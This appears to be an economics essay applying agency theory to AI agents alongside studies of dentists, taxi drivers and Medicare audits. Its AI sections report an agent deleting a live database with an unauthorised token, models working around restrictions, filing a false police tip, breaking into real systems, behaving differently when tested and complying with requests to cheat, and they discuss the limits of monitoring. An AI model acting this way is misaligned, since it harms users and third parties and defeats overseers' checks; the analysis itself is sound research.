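The certificate has weaknesses as a substitute for a client's own checks. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses both the auditor and which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That is true only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses,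 and a company that mainly earned fees and commissions would gain by certifying more agents.

An insurer may also require the client to do more checking. Hopkins suggests that insurers ask applicants who will check the AI system's output, what qualifications those people have and what training users will receive. If a law firm bought insurance so that it could stop reading its AI system's drafts, the insurer might still require a lawyer to read them.

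### Little data and many claims at once

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have few for AI agents. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 similar agents for a year without a claim. By the rule of three, up to 1% of them might still cause a claim each year. If a claim costs $1 million, the average yearly cost per agent could be from almost nothing to $10,000. The record also becomes less useful whenever a developer changes the model.

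The customers who want cover most may also be the riskiest. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. About nine in ten were interested in cover for generative AI. Interest was strongest among heavy users and companies that had already had serious AI incidents (Carrier Management, 2025). If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, cautious companies may find it too expensive, which would leave the insurer with riskier customers than it had planned for.

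More data would not remove the danger that one fault could harm many clients at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. Two copies of a model are much more likely than two surgeons to make the same mistake.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI agents, and each company has a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. The insurer can expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $13 million. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

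Partial correlation is enough to cause trouble. If σ is the standard deviation of one client's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two clients' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss across *n* clients is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

In the example, σ is about $10,000. With 10,000 independent clients, the formula gives about $100 per client. With a correlation of only 0.01, it gives about $1,000, and adding more clients cannot reduce it below that. Arrow noticed the same difficulty with epidemics, which make many people ill at once. An insurer can limit how many customers it covers who use any one model, but this works poorly if most businesses want the same few models.

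Repeated errors also lead to disputes about how many claims there are. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan explain that an insurer might treat them as one claim, with a single deductible and limit, or as many claims, each with its own. Suppose an accountancy firm's AI tool makes the same mistake for 200 clients, costing each $20,000, and the firm's policy pays up to $1 million per claim after a $5,000 deductible. If the mistakes count as one claim, the insurer pays $1 million of the $4 million loss. If they count as 200 claims, and the policy has no overall limit, it pays $3 million. But if the deductible were $25,000, the insurer would pay nothing on 200 separate claims, because each loss would be smaller than the deductible.

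## How far the theory carries over to machine agents

Pay, inspection and insurance influence a surgeon because he wants the bonus, fears the fine and would like to keep his premiums low. An AI system that prescribes acne cream has no bank account or career, so a theory based on such motives may not apply to it.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued that much of the theory applies to machine agents. They compared a human agent's contract with the reward function that developers use to train some AI systems. A reward function scores whatever the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An ideal contract would similarly fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, so that serving the principal always brought the agent the highest reward.

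Nobody can write a complete contract, one that covers every situation, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort and courts cannot verify every fact. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Developers overlook some situations, decide that others are not worth the engineering time, and do not know how to teach a system some of the things they want.

In one example, the AI company OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. Instead, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the course. It pursued a different goal from the one its designers wanted, without being lazy or dishonest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought this difference in goals was enough to create an agency problem. They called such systems "weakly strategic" and reserved "strongly strategic" for systems that might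 resist changes to their rewards or evade a shutdown.

Some of the economists' results carry over directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that paying for the measurable part of a job can make the rest of it worse. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed might produce better driving.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) similarly argue that AI agents that run on language models have private information, and that their goals can diverge from the principal's. An agent may have read material that its supervisor has not, it may not reveal the reasoning behind its answer, and the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour are hard to interpret. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise treats the difference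 between what people want from an AI agent and what it does as a source of agency costs.

The remedies may not carry over as well as the diagnosis. Rauba and colleagues illustrate their remedies with a gold miner who works harder for a bonus, but it is unclear what the bonus would be for a machine. Kolt doubts that pay, monitoring and penalties will work well on AI agents.

### What the models assume

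In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used agency theory to dispute a disaster predicted by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had suggested that AI systems would become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit, and that people would gradually lose control of their society. Hanson replied that this was an agency problem, and that agency models usually predict modest losses even though they assume agents who reason perfectly. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse if all the available advisers became cleverer.

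Other researchers objected in 2020 that the models could not settle the question either way. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas people fear that advanced AI will find a harmful action nobody had considered. The models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, and they rarely include an agent who is generally more intelligent than the principal. Their results depend too heavily on details to show in general how much a principal would lose by delegating to a machine agent.

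The condition for deterring bad decisions by inspection, *pqF* ≥ *g*, illustrates the first objection. A hospital can use it to deter unnecessary operations because it can estimate what a surgeon gains from one. But it cannot estimate *g* for misconduct it has never imagined, or tell its inspectors what to look for. Economists could model this kind of ignorance, but whether the model predicted disasters would depend on what they had assumed.

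A more basic objection is that classical game theory assumes every player has beliefs and desires. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that this assumption cannot simply be extended to AI. Hila still uses decision theory to model the people who rely on AI, but treats AI errors as an uncertain part of their environment, like the weather.

Agency theory can therefore describe the problem without predicting how bad it will be. Whether its remedies work depends on which of its assumptions about people also hold for machines.

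### The premises compared

| Premise about a human agent | What takes its place in a machine agent |
|---|---|
| It has interests of its own | Goals and habits from training, which may differ from the user's |
| It dislikes effort | Computing costs, which the vendor or the user pays |
| It dislikes risk | Whatever caution its training produced |
| It has wealth to lose | The wealth of the companies and people behind it |
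| It cares about its reputation | The developer's and vendor's concern for theirs |
| Professional training gave it ethical standards | Safety training and written rules |
| Others can sue it | Claims against the user, vendor or developer |

A surgeon has his own interests before anyone hires him, whereas a machine agent gets its goals from training. Its developer could in principle make those goals match the user's, but training is imperfect, and one developer serves many users with different aims. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described test cases in which models pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. These cases show that a machine's goals can conflict with its principal's, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

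A machine does not find the hundredth case file more tedious than the first, so it has no equivalent of *W*(*a*), the burden of the action in Arrow's model. But computing costs money, so a vendor that charges a flat fee can shirk by running a cheaper model or cutting the analysis short, and the customer may not notice.

Many machine failures have nothing to do with motivation. Kolt describes a customer-service agent that gives out wrong information because the situation is unfamiliar. A bonus would not help, just as it would not help an honest surgeon who cannot read a scan. The remedy is better training, or a rule that sends unfamiliar cases to someone else.

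Risk aversion is the main reason a landlord cannot charge a fixed rent and let the tenant keep the whole harvest. A machine has no livelihood to protect, so it does not need compensation for bearing risk. Harris and Raviv's result implies that monitoring it should be pointless, because the principal could give it the full stake in the outcome.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote that, for a machine, "selling the firm to the agent" is equivalent to giving it the true human utility function, a reward that covers everything people care about. They suggested that a system that labels photographs on a social network might also receive rewards based on advertising revenue, the size of the network and bad publicity, which would at least penalise offensive labels. But a full stake requires a measure of everything the owner values, and the lack of one caused the problem in the first place. Arrow's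 tenant needs no such measure because he keeps the actual harvest. A machine with a faulty reward is more like the surgeon who earns a bonus for operating and stops diagnosing, and a stronger reward makes its behaviour worse.

Training rewards also work differently from pay. A bonus motivates a surgeon because he expects to receive it. A training reward changes a system's behaviour before anyone uses the system, and a typical system receives nothing for a good decision afterwards. Its penalty *F* for a bad decision is effectively zero, so inspection cannot deter it. Inspection can still find errors for the developer to correct, and it can deter the company behind the system. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health relies on both.

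Developers could perhaps train a machine to value having its own money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would artificially create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to resolve. Similarly, a machine that valued its freedom might resist being switched off, which would weaken one of the principal's main safeguards.

Reputation works through companies too. A developer whose models misbehave may lose customers, and Kolt notes an argument that developers could train their systems to take this risk into account. So the long-term reviews in Radner's model can still motivate a developer, if customers can recognise bad work and trace it to the right company.

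Law and custom fill the gaps in a human agent's contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human mover who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function does not mention vases. The human's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks round the vase because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

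They hoped for machines that could work out which norms applied, because they thought norms vary too much with circumstances for developers to fill these gaps with a fixed list. Nobody would mind a broken vase, for example, if the robot's boxes held urgent medical equipment. A current language model knows more than the robot in the example, since it has read enough to know that people dislike broken vases, but it may still fail to follow a norm it knows, as a surgeon may.

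### Who pays for a machine's mistakes

A client can sue a surgeon, but not a piece of software. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which Kolt cites, an agent must be a person, an organisation, a government or something else that can legally have rights and obligations. An AI system ordinarily cannot, so the practical question is which of the people and companies behind it should pay.

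In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes the owner of an AI agent, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from the principal for whom it acts. For example, a vendor may own an agent that acts for a customer. Ferreira traces responsibility to the principal while the principal's authorisation lasts, and to the owner if the agent has no principal.

Responsibility can also be unclear within one organisation. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an agent that explains parental leave, calculates an employee's entitlement and files the request. If the agent makes a mistake, responsibility could fall to human resources, the IT department, the compliance team or whoever is in charge of leave requests, so the company needs to decide in advance who is responsible.

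Who bears the losses affects how careful vendors and customers are. Suppose an AI agent causes a $100,000 loss for 5% of its customers each year. A customer could cut the risk to 4% by spending $3,000 on supervision, but this would prevent an average loss of only $1,000. The vendor could cut it to 1% by spending $1,000 per customer on a confirmation step, which would prevent an average loss of $4,000. If the contract leaves all losses with the customer, the vendor gains from adding this step only if customers can recognise a safer product and will pay more for it. Making the vendor liable would give it a direct reason to add the step, although insurance with a fixed premium could weaken that reason.

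### What is easier to check, and what is harder

Machines can record what they do much more fully than surgeons can, so a developer can review an agent's past actions in a way that a hospital could not review years of a surgeon's operations. Kolt notes that developers can have an AI agent log its actions automatically and can often read its intermediate reasoning, although agents may produce far too much text for a user to follow. Fortune (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gained internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems.

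Developers can also have a system repeat a decision. A hospital that compares surgeons has to allow for some of them taking harder cases, but a developer can give a system the same case a thousand times, change one fact and see whether the decision changes. Test results for one copy of the system also apply to identical copies, whereas a hospital can learn little about one surgeon from another's record.

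These advantages help more with hidden action than with hidden information. A programmer can see from a log which files an agent deleted, but a patient cannot tell from one whether the agent chose the right cream. Rauba and colleagues add that agents typically compose their explanations after making a decision, so an explanation may not reveal how the agent reached it.

Kolt argues that the speed and scale of AI agents make them even harder to check than human specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* illustrates the scale. At one transcript a minute, reading them all would take about 4,000 people a year of full-time work.

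Random samples are of limited help when serious failures are this rare. If each of the three incidents among the 141,006 runs involved a single run, a reviewer who checked a random tenth of the runs would have had a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of seeing at least one. Finding rare failures requires a way to search every run that takes little effort, or some sign of which runs to examine.

Models may also behave differently in tests, which makes them harder to check. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the model showed clear signs of recognising tests in three families of extreme scenarios, such as opportunities for blackmail. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. According to Upstox, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test, but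 Anthropic did not think this prevented the company from learning about important problems.

Suppose a system fails in 1% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and never fails those. Its failure rate in testing will be 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate, and running more tests will only make the wrong figure look more precise. Surgeons may also take more care when the head of surgery is watching. In both cases it helps to review ordinary work afterwards, and logs make this easier with machines.

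### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Aquino interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, who had given the agent a routine programming task. The agent, which was using Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

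The agent found that some login credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed every operation, including deletion. The volume had the same name in the staging environment and the live system, and the hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. The agent deleted the live data and the backup. Crane watched the deletion, which took nine seconds, and was still restoring the service 30 hours later.

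Nothing in this account suggests that the agent's interests conflicted with Crane's. It was trying to finish his task. The immediate cause seems to have been missing knowledge, since the agent apparently did not realise that its command would affect the live system. Poor specification made the mistake possible. Crane had included explicit safety rules, but the token's permissions were far broader than the task required.

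The agent also used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which most human programmers would recognise as off limits. This is another example of the vase problem. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic had also seen Opus 4.6 aggressively acquire authentication tokens during internal use.

An access token with narrower permissions or a confirmation step would probably have saved the database, while a bonus, a fine or a monthly review of a tenth of the agent's decisions would not have. When an agent can do irreversible damage in nine seconds, limits on what it can do are more useful than inspection afterwards.

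### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

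Working around restrictions suggests that the tasks were poorly specified, because the models prioritised finishing them over respecting their limits. The false tip may also have involved missing knowledge, if the model lacked the information that real detectives might read it. It had no obvious incentive to mislead them. The delay illustrates the weakness of logs, which protect nobody until someone reads them.

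The break-ins that Anthropic found in its test runs are easier to classify, because Anthropic could rerun one of them. Claude was doing hacking exercises designed by an outside company. The Next Web reports that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

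The models had false information about where they were, but this missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, at least for Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, that model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Better information alone would therefore not have been a reliable safeguard.

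Anthropic found little sign of conflicting interests. The models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic has a commercial reason to reach this conclusion, but it published the transcript so that others could check it.

### People who ask machines to cheat

PocketOS and Anthropic did not want the damage their agents caused. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied principals who might want their agents to misbehave. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

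Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and others gave a machine instructions for reporting them. The share who were honest depended heavily on the form of the instructions:

| How participants reported or gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
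| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they do not have to spell out the dishonest act. For example, someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two". A principal may therefore leave instructions vague because it is convenient, and not only by oversight.

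In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The machine agents (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) overwhelmingly complied.

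Newer models may refuse more often. In these experiments, warnings reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, inserted alongside the user's instructions. Such bans are hard to apply widely because somebody has to anticipate and prohibit each kind of cheating, the same difficulty that makes contracts incomplete.

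The principal's interests conflict here with those of whoever the lie harms, not with the agent's. The machine had the result of the die roll and did what the principal wanted. By the usual standard of agency theory, it was the better agent because it disobeyed the principal less. For this reason, Kolt argues that AI agents should not be loyal only to their users.

Arrow hoped that conscience would stop agents from cheating their principals. In these experiments, conscience also stopped many human agents from cheating on a principal's behalf. A company that replaces its accountants with machines may lose some of that protection without noticing, because the accountants' scruples often protected people outside the company.

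## Do specialists take advantage of clients who cannot check them?

Some specialists could profit from a client's ignorance and would probably get away with it. Most of them will still serve the client properly if professional conscience works as Arrow hoped, but hardly any will if only pay and the fear of discovery matter. Several economists have tested which prediction holds, starting with the simplest method, which is to send real specialists a client whose needs the researchers already know.

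### One patient, 180 dentists

For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) recruited a man in his twenties with shallow decay between two teeth. The decay had not got through the enamel, and under Swiss guidelines a dentist should leave such a tooth alone and check it again in a year. Four dentists helping with the study examined him separately and agreed. He then took the same x-ray to 180 dentists, whom the researchers had picked at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich, and asked each for a diagnosis and a recommendation.

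The researchers counted any recommendation of a filling as overtreatment. Fifty dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one. Their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550). They disagreed about the treatment, proposing from one to six fillings and naming at least 13 different teeth among them.

Most Swiss dentists are self-employed, so a dentist with free time can earn more by recommending treatment. Those who recommended fillings could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. This fits the idea that some dentists recommend unnecessary treatment when business is slow, but bad dentists may also have fewer patients. Dentists who displayed their price level in the practice, as the law requires, were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling, perhaps because people who follow one rule tend to follow others.

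The patient's clothes seemed to matter too. When he dressed as a student, 17 of 45 dentists recommended a filling, compared with 9 of 45 when he wore a good suit and an expensive watch. On the other 90 visits, he mentioned that he had also sent his x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice, and 12 of 45 recommended a filling whichever outfit he wore. Overall, mentioning the website made no significant difference.

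The four reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error, and if every unnecessary filling were an honest mistake, wearing a suit should not have reduced the number. But the effect of the suit rests on a difference of eight visits, and Gottschalk and colleagues accept that mistakes may explain part of their results. One of the reference dentists suggested a kinder explanation, that a dentist might fill a student's tooth early because the student seemed less likely to come back for check-ups. These results do not prove that all 50 dentists were lying, so the 28% is best read as a ceiling on deliberate exploitation in this case.

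A second opinion can be worth paying for. Suppose that 30% of patients need a filling and dentists always tell them so, but also recommend one to 28% of the patients who don't. Out of 100 patients, 30 then get a correct recommendation and about 20 get an unnecessary one, so about 40% of recommended fillings are unnecessary. A second dentist would contradict an unnecessary recommendation 72% of the time, saving the patient 535 francs. The average saving is about 150 francs (0.4 × 0.72 × 535), which is more than the second visit's cost of about 93 francs. By the same method, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a second opinion is worth its cost as long as fewer than 47% of patients need the treatment. The method assumes that dentists' errors are independent, which is doubtful if many of them learned the same bad habit.

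### Taxi rides in Athens

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) studied taxi drivers in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* partly because a driver who takes an unnecessarily long route cannot as easily claim it was an honest mistake. They noted that Henry Schneider's earlier undercover study of car mechanics had found widespread mistreatment but could not rule out incompetence.

Their undercover passengers worked in groups of three, taking separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination a minute or two apart. The first named the destination in Greek, the second added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same as the second, but in English. Each carried a hidden GPS recorder so the researchers could reconstruct the route and work out the correct fare. They counted an unnecessary detour as overtreatment. Overcharging meant asking too much for the distance driven,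 for example by using the night tariff during the day or inventing a surcharge.

The full experiment covered 348 rides on 16 routes. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers took both kinds of passenger who admitted to not knowing the city on detours about twice as long as the local's. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) reports that drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers but 6% of the Greek speakers. Fares are the same all over Greece, so a Greek visitor would probably know them even without knowing the streets.

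Drivers therefore tended to cheat passengers on whatever the passengers seemed not to know. This is better evidence of exploitation than a high rate of cheating alone. Drivers did not take foreigners on longer detours than Greek visitors. They would have done so if they had picked on foreigners for being less likely to complain to the authorities or take the same taxi again, an explanation that Balafoutas and colleagues considered.

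Detours added less than €1 to the average fare, and an overcharged passenger paid only about €3 too much. More surprisingly, 77% of the English speakers paid the correct fare for the route they took, even though the drivers kept everything they collected and, with about 14,000 taxis in the city, were unlikely to meet the same passenger again.

The experiment shows that most drivers were honest with foreigners about the fare, but it doesn't show why. Conscience seems to explain it, but fear of losing their licence could too. If losing a taxi licence would cost a driver €30,000, a one in 10,000 chance of losing it would be enough to deter him from stealing €3.

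### What agents do with their own houses

Another way to test whether specialists serve their clients fully is to look at what they do for themselves. An American estate agent who sells a client's house typically keeps 1.5% of the price, after sharing a 6% commission with the buyer's agent and both agents' firms. If holding out raises the price by $10,000, the owner gains $9,400 and the agent gains $150. Although the agent is paid by results, $150 may not be worth another week of viewings, so the agent has a reason to talk the owner into accepting an early offer.

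Levitt and Syverson's *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (2005) compared houses that real estate agents sold for clients with houses that agents owned and sold for themselves. The data covered 98,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes, according to NBER's summary, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* After allowing for many housing characteristics, Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

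On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, or about $10,400 after commission. That is roughly $1,100 for each extra day of waiting. Few owners would turn that down if they understood the choice.

Still, the agents' houses may have been better in ways the records missed, and agents may be more patient sellers than families who have to move by a certain date. Neither possibility obviously explains why Levitt and Syverson found a larger gap where agents had a greater advantage in information. But an average gap does not show whether a few agents gave terrible advice or nearly all of them gave slightly hasty advice. Agents may even believe their advice, having learned over the years that quick sales earn them a good living.

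### Doctors as patients

A doctor who becomes a patient knows much more than most patients, so comparing the two groups shows how far knowledge protects people. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) makes this comparison for childbirth. The data are birth records from California and Texas, according to the American Economic Association. Mothers who were physicians were about 10% less likely than comparable mothers to have a caesarean section. If 30 in 100 other mothers had one, for example, about 27 in 100 physicians would.

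Physicians' choice of hospital and obstetrician explained only a quarter of the gap in caesarean rates between them and other mothers. Physicians may also have a stronger dislike of surgery. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers compared hospitals that belonged to health maintenance organisations, a form of prepaid plan, with other hospitals, because providers in the two groups stood to gain different amounts from operating. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and Rehavi (2013) reported that financial incentives had a large effect on whether other mothers had caesareans but hardly any on whether physicians did, a pattern that a general dislike of surgery would not produce. Physicians also had better health outcomes, so the additional operations on other mothers do not seem to have helped them much.

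The obstetricians may not have been cheating consciously. When a labour is going slowly and the case for operating is balanced, money may influence the decision without the doctor noticing. A patient who is also a physician can ask why an operation is needed, and the doctor then has to find a medical reason.

*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) made a broader comparison and found a much smaller difference between physicians who were patients themselves and other patients. It measured how often each group received care that guidelines recommend and avoided care that guidelines consider of little value. It used ten years of records from the US Military Health System, according to the medical journal CMAJ. Physicians did only slightly better, "but not by much and not always".

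The two studies differ in what they measured. Johnson and Rehavi studied a single decision that could affect the provider's income. Frakes, Gruber and Jena included many decisions in which nobody gains by treating the patient badly. Some failures to get useful care may also be the patient's own doing, since doctors put off their own check-ups too. The military setting probably also matters, because doctors on a military salary earn nothing extra for ordering another test, although the system also buys care from civilian doctors who may earn more by doing so.

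Another explanation from Frakes, Gruber and Jena, quoted in The Hospitalist, is that even very well-informed patients may generally defer to the doctor treating them. A dermatologist with a bad back, for example, is in some ways an ordinary patient. If doctors do defer when they are patients, the comparison understates what a fully informed patient could achieve.

The finding that doctors give other doctors nearly the same unnecessary care as everybody else is evidence against blaming most bad medical care on exploitation. These doctors are probably not taking advantage of patients' ignorance. They are more likely to be following habit or to believe in the treatment.

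### A market built in the laboratory

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) set up experimental markets where, unlike field researchers, they could change the rules one at a time. They had 936 students act as sellers or clients for 16 rounds. In each round a client had either a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and only the seller found out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and cured both. A cure was worth 10 points to the client. Sellers announced their prices before clients decided whether to buy.

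The researchers tested every combination of four rules:

- Liability required the seller to provide a treatment that worked.
- Verifiability required the seller to charge for the treatment actually provided.
- Reputation allowed clients to recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition allowed clients to choose among four sellers.

Standard theory predicts that without any of these rules nobody will trade, because sellers would always provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Either liability or verifiability alone should solve the problem. Under verifiability, a seller can charge 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, making a profit of 4 points either way. The seller then has no reason to lie, and clients have no reason to stay away.

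| Rules in force | Serious problems undertreated | Clients overcharged, when the seller had the chance | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability and verifiability | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |
| Reputation | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 79% | 13% |

Liability made by far the largest difference, but it did not make sellers more honest. It took away one way of cheating, and they went on overcharging at a rate that was not significantly lower than before. Reputation reduced overcharging when there was no other protection, but not undertreatment. Competition cut prices and attracted more clients without significantly changing how sellers treated them. (The rise in undertreatment from 53% to 73% could be chance.)

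Surprisingly, verifiability had almost no effect. Only about 4% of price offers under this rule made the two treatments equally profitable. Sellers more often charged about 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which earned them profits of 4 and 2 points respectively, and many then provided the cheap one regardless of need. When sellers made the profits equal, they gave about 40% of clients with minor problems the expensive treatment for no financial gain.

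Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their clients. At prices of 4 and 8, the most common of these offers, a seller earned 2 points from either treatment. Curing a minor problem cheaply left the client with 6 points, while the expensive cure left the client with 2, the same as the seller. The evidence comes from a small number of offers, but it is a problem for the argument for fixed salaries. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that an agent with nothing to gain either way would do what the principal preferred, and these sellers often did not.

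In the market without any of the four rules, just over a quarter of sellers provided the right treatment in every round, although nobody could force them to. About as many always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one.

The experiment can show what a change of rules does, because everything else stayed the same, but not how often real specialists cheat. The students earned about €14 each, had no professional training and never saw anyone in pain. They also seldom overtreated clients, though overtreatment seems to be a major problem in medicine. A likely reason is that a student could charge for the expensive treatment without providing it, which is more profitable than providing it unnecessarily, whereas a dentist can hardly bill a patient for a filling without drilling the tooth.

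The liability rule was also stronger than any real one, because the computer enforced it perfectly. A court may be unable to tell whether a patient's headache has gone.

### How many specialists, and how much

In both undercover studies, most specialists did not take advantage of the client. Of the dentists, 72% recommended no filling, and 77% of the drivers who carried English speakers charged the right fare. The rest were probably not all dishonest, since some of the dentists must have made mistakes and drivers overcharged a few Greek speakers too. In the published version of the taxi study, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) estimate that seeming not to know the tariff raised the chance of a manipulated bill by about 15 percentage points. A reasonable guess from these two markets is that when a specialist can gain from a client's ignorance, it costs the client something in 15–25% of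 encounters, not counting detours, which were more common but cost less.

Each dentist saw the test patient only once, so the 28% is a share of encounters rather than of dentists. It could come from a minority who always overtreat or from a profession in which everyone occasionally does. The laboratory results suggest a mixture, with some people who never cheat, some who always do and many in between. Knowing the real proportions would be useful because a licensing board can strike off a few persistent offenders but needs another way to deal with occasional lapses by everybody.

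The average loss in these markets is moderate. A healthy patient who accepted the recommendation of a randomly chosen Zurich dentist would spend, on average, about 150 francs on unnecessary fillings (28% of 535). The house sellers lost more money, but it was a small part of the sale price. An unnecessary caesarean is more serious because it is major surgery.

Neither prediction was entirely right. Specialists responded to money and to what the client seemed to know, as the incentive theorists would expect, but far fewer of them cheated than could have. If the chance of good treatment, *r*, is 0.72, the earlier condition *rG* > (1 − *r*)*L* implies that a client should rely on a specialist when her loss from bad treatment would be less than about 2.6 times her gain from good treatment. Treatment for a toothache easily meets this condition, but it is harder to meet for an operation that might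 do lasting damage. Using 0.72 for surgery also assumes that surgeons are about as reliable as dentists in Zurich.

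## Does monitoring specialists pay, and does it weaken their good faith?

If specialists fail their clients in about one encounter in five, a principal has good reason to check their work. But checking costs money and may offend specialists who would have behaved well anyway. Economists have measured the savings from two large audit programmes. Most of their evidence on whether checking weakens good faith comes from experiments with students and ordinary employees.

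### Medicare's audits of hospital stays

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people, generally pays a hospital a fixed sum per stay that depends on the diagnosis but not on the length of the stay. This makes short stays very profitable. In 2011, Medicare told four private audit firms to start reclaiming payments for unnecessary stays. At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4% of all admissions.

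Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, estimated the audits' effect by comparing neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of the border between two audit firms' regions, before and after 2011. Some firms audited far more than others. Comparing hospitals across a border avoided the bias that would have come from comparing heavily audited hospitals with the rest, since the firms sought out hospitals that made errors. Where a firm audited one extra percentage point of admissions, hospitals were admitting about 2% fewer Medicare patients by the following year.

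Shi found that Medicare saved $24–29 for every dollar it spent on audits. The lower figure is based on one extra percentage point of auditing at a typical hospital, which by 2015 had cost Medicare $88,000 and saved it $2.08 million, including $232,000 in recovered money. Nearly 90% of the saving came from stays that hospitals no longer billed for. Policymakers had judged the programme only by the money it recovered, which on these figures would put the return at about $2.60 per dollar, a ninth of Shi's lower figure.

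This response is larger than the deterrence condition would suggest. A hospital that lost an audit usually only had to return the payment. With a 4% chance of that, an unnecessary stay would still be profitable on average unless the profit was less than 4% of the payment. The firms used software to pick out suspicious claims, so the risk was higher for some stays, but deliberate cheats should still have found many of those stays worth billing.

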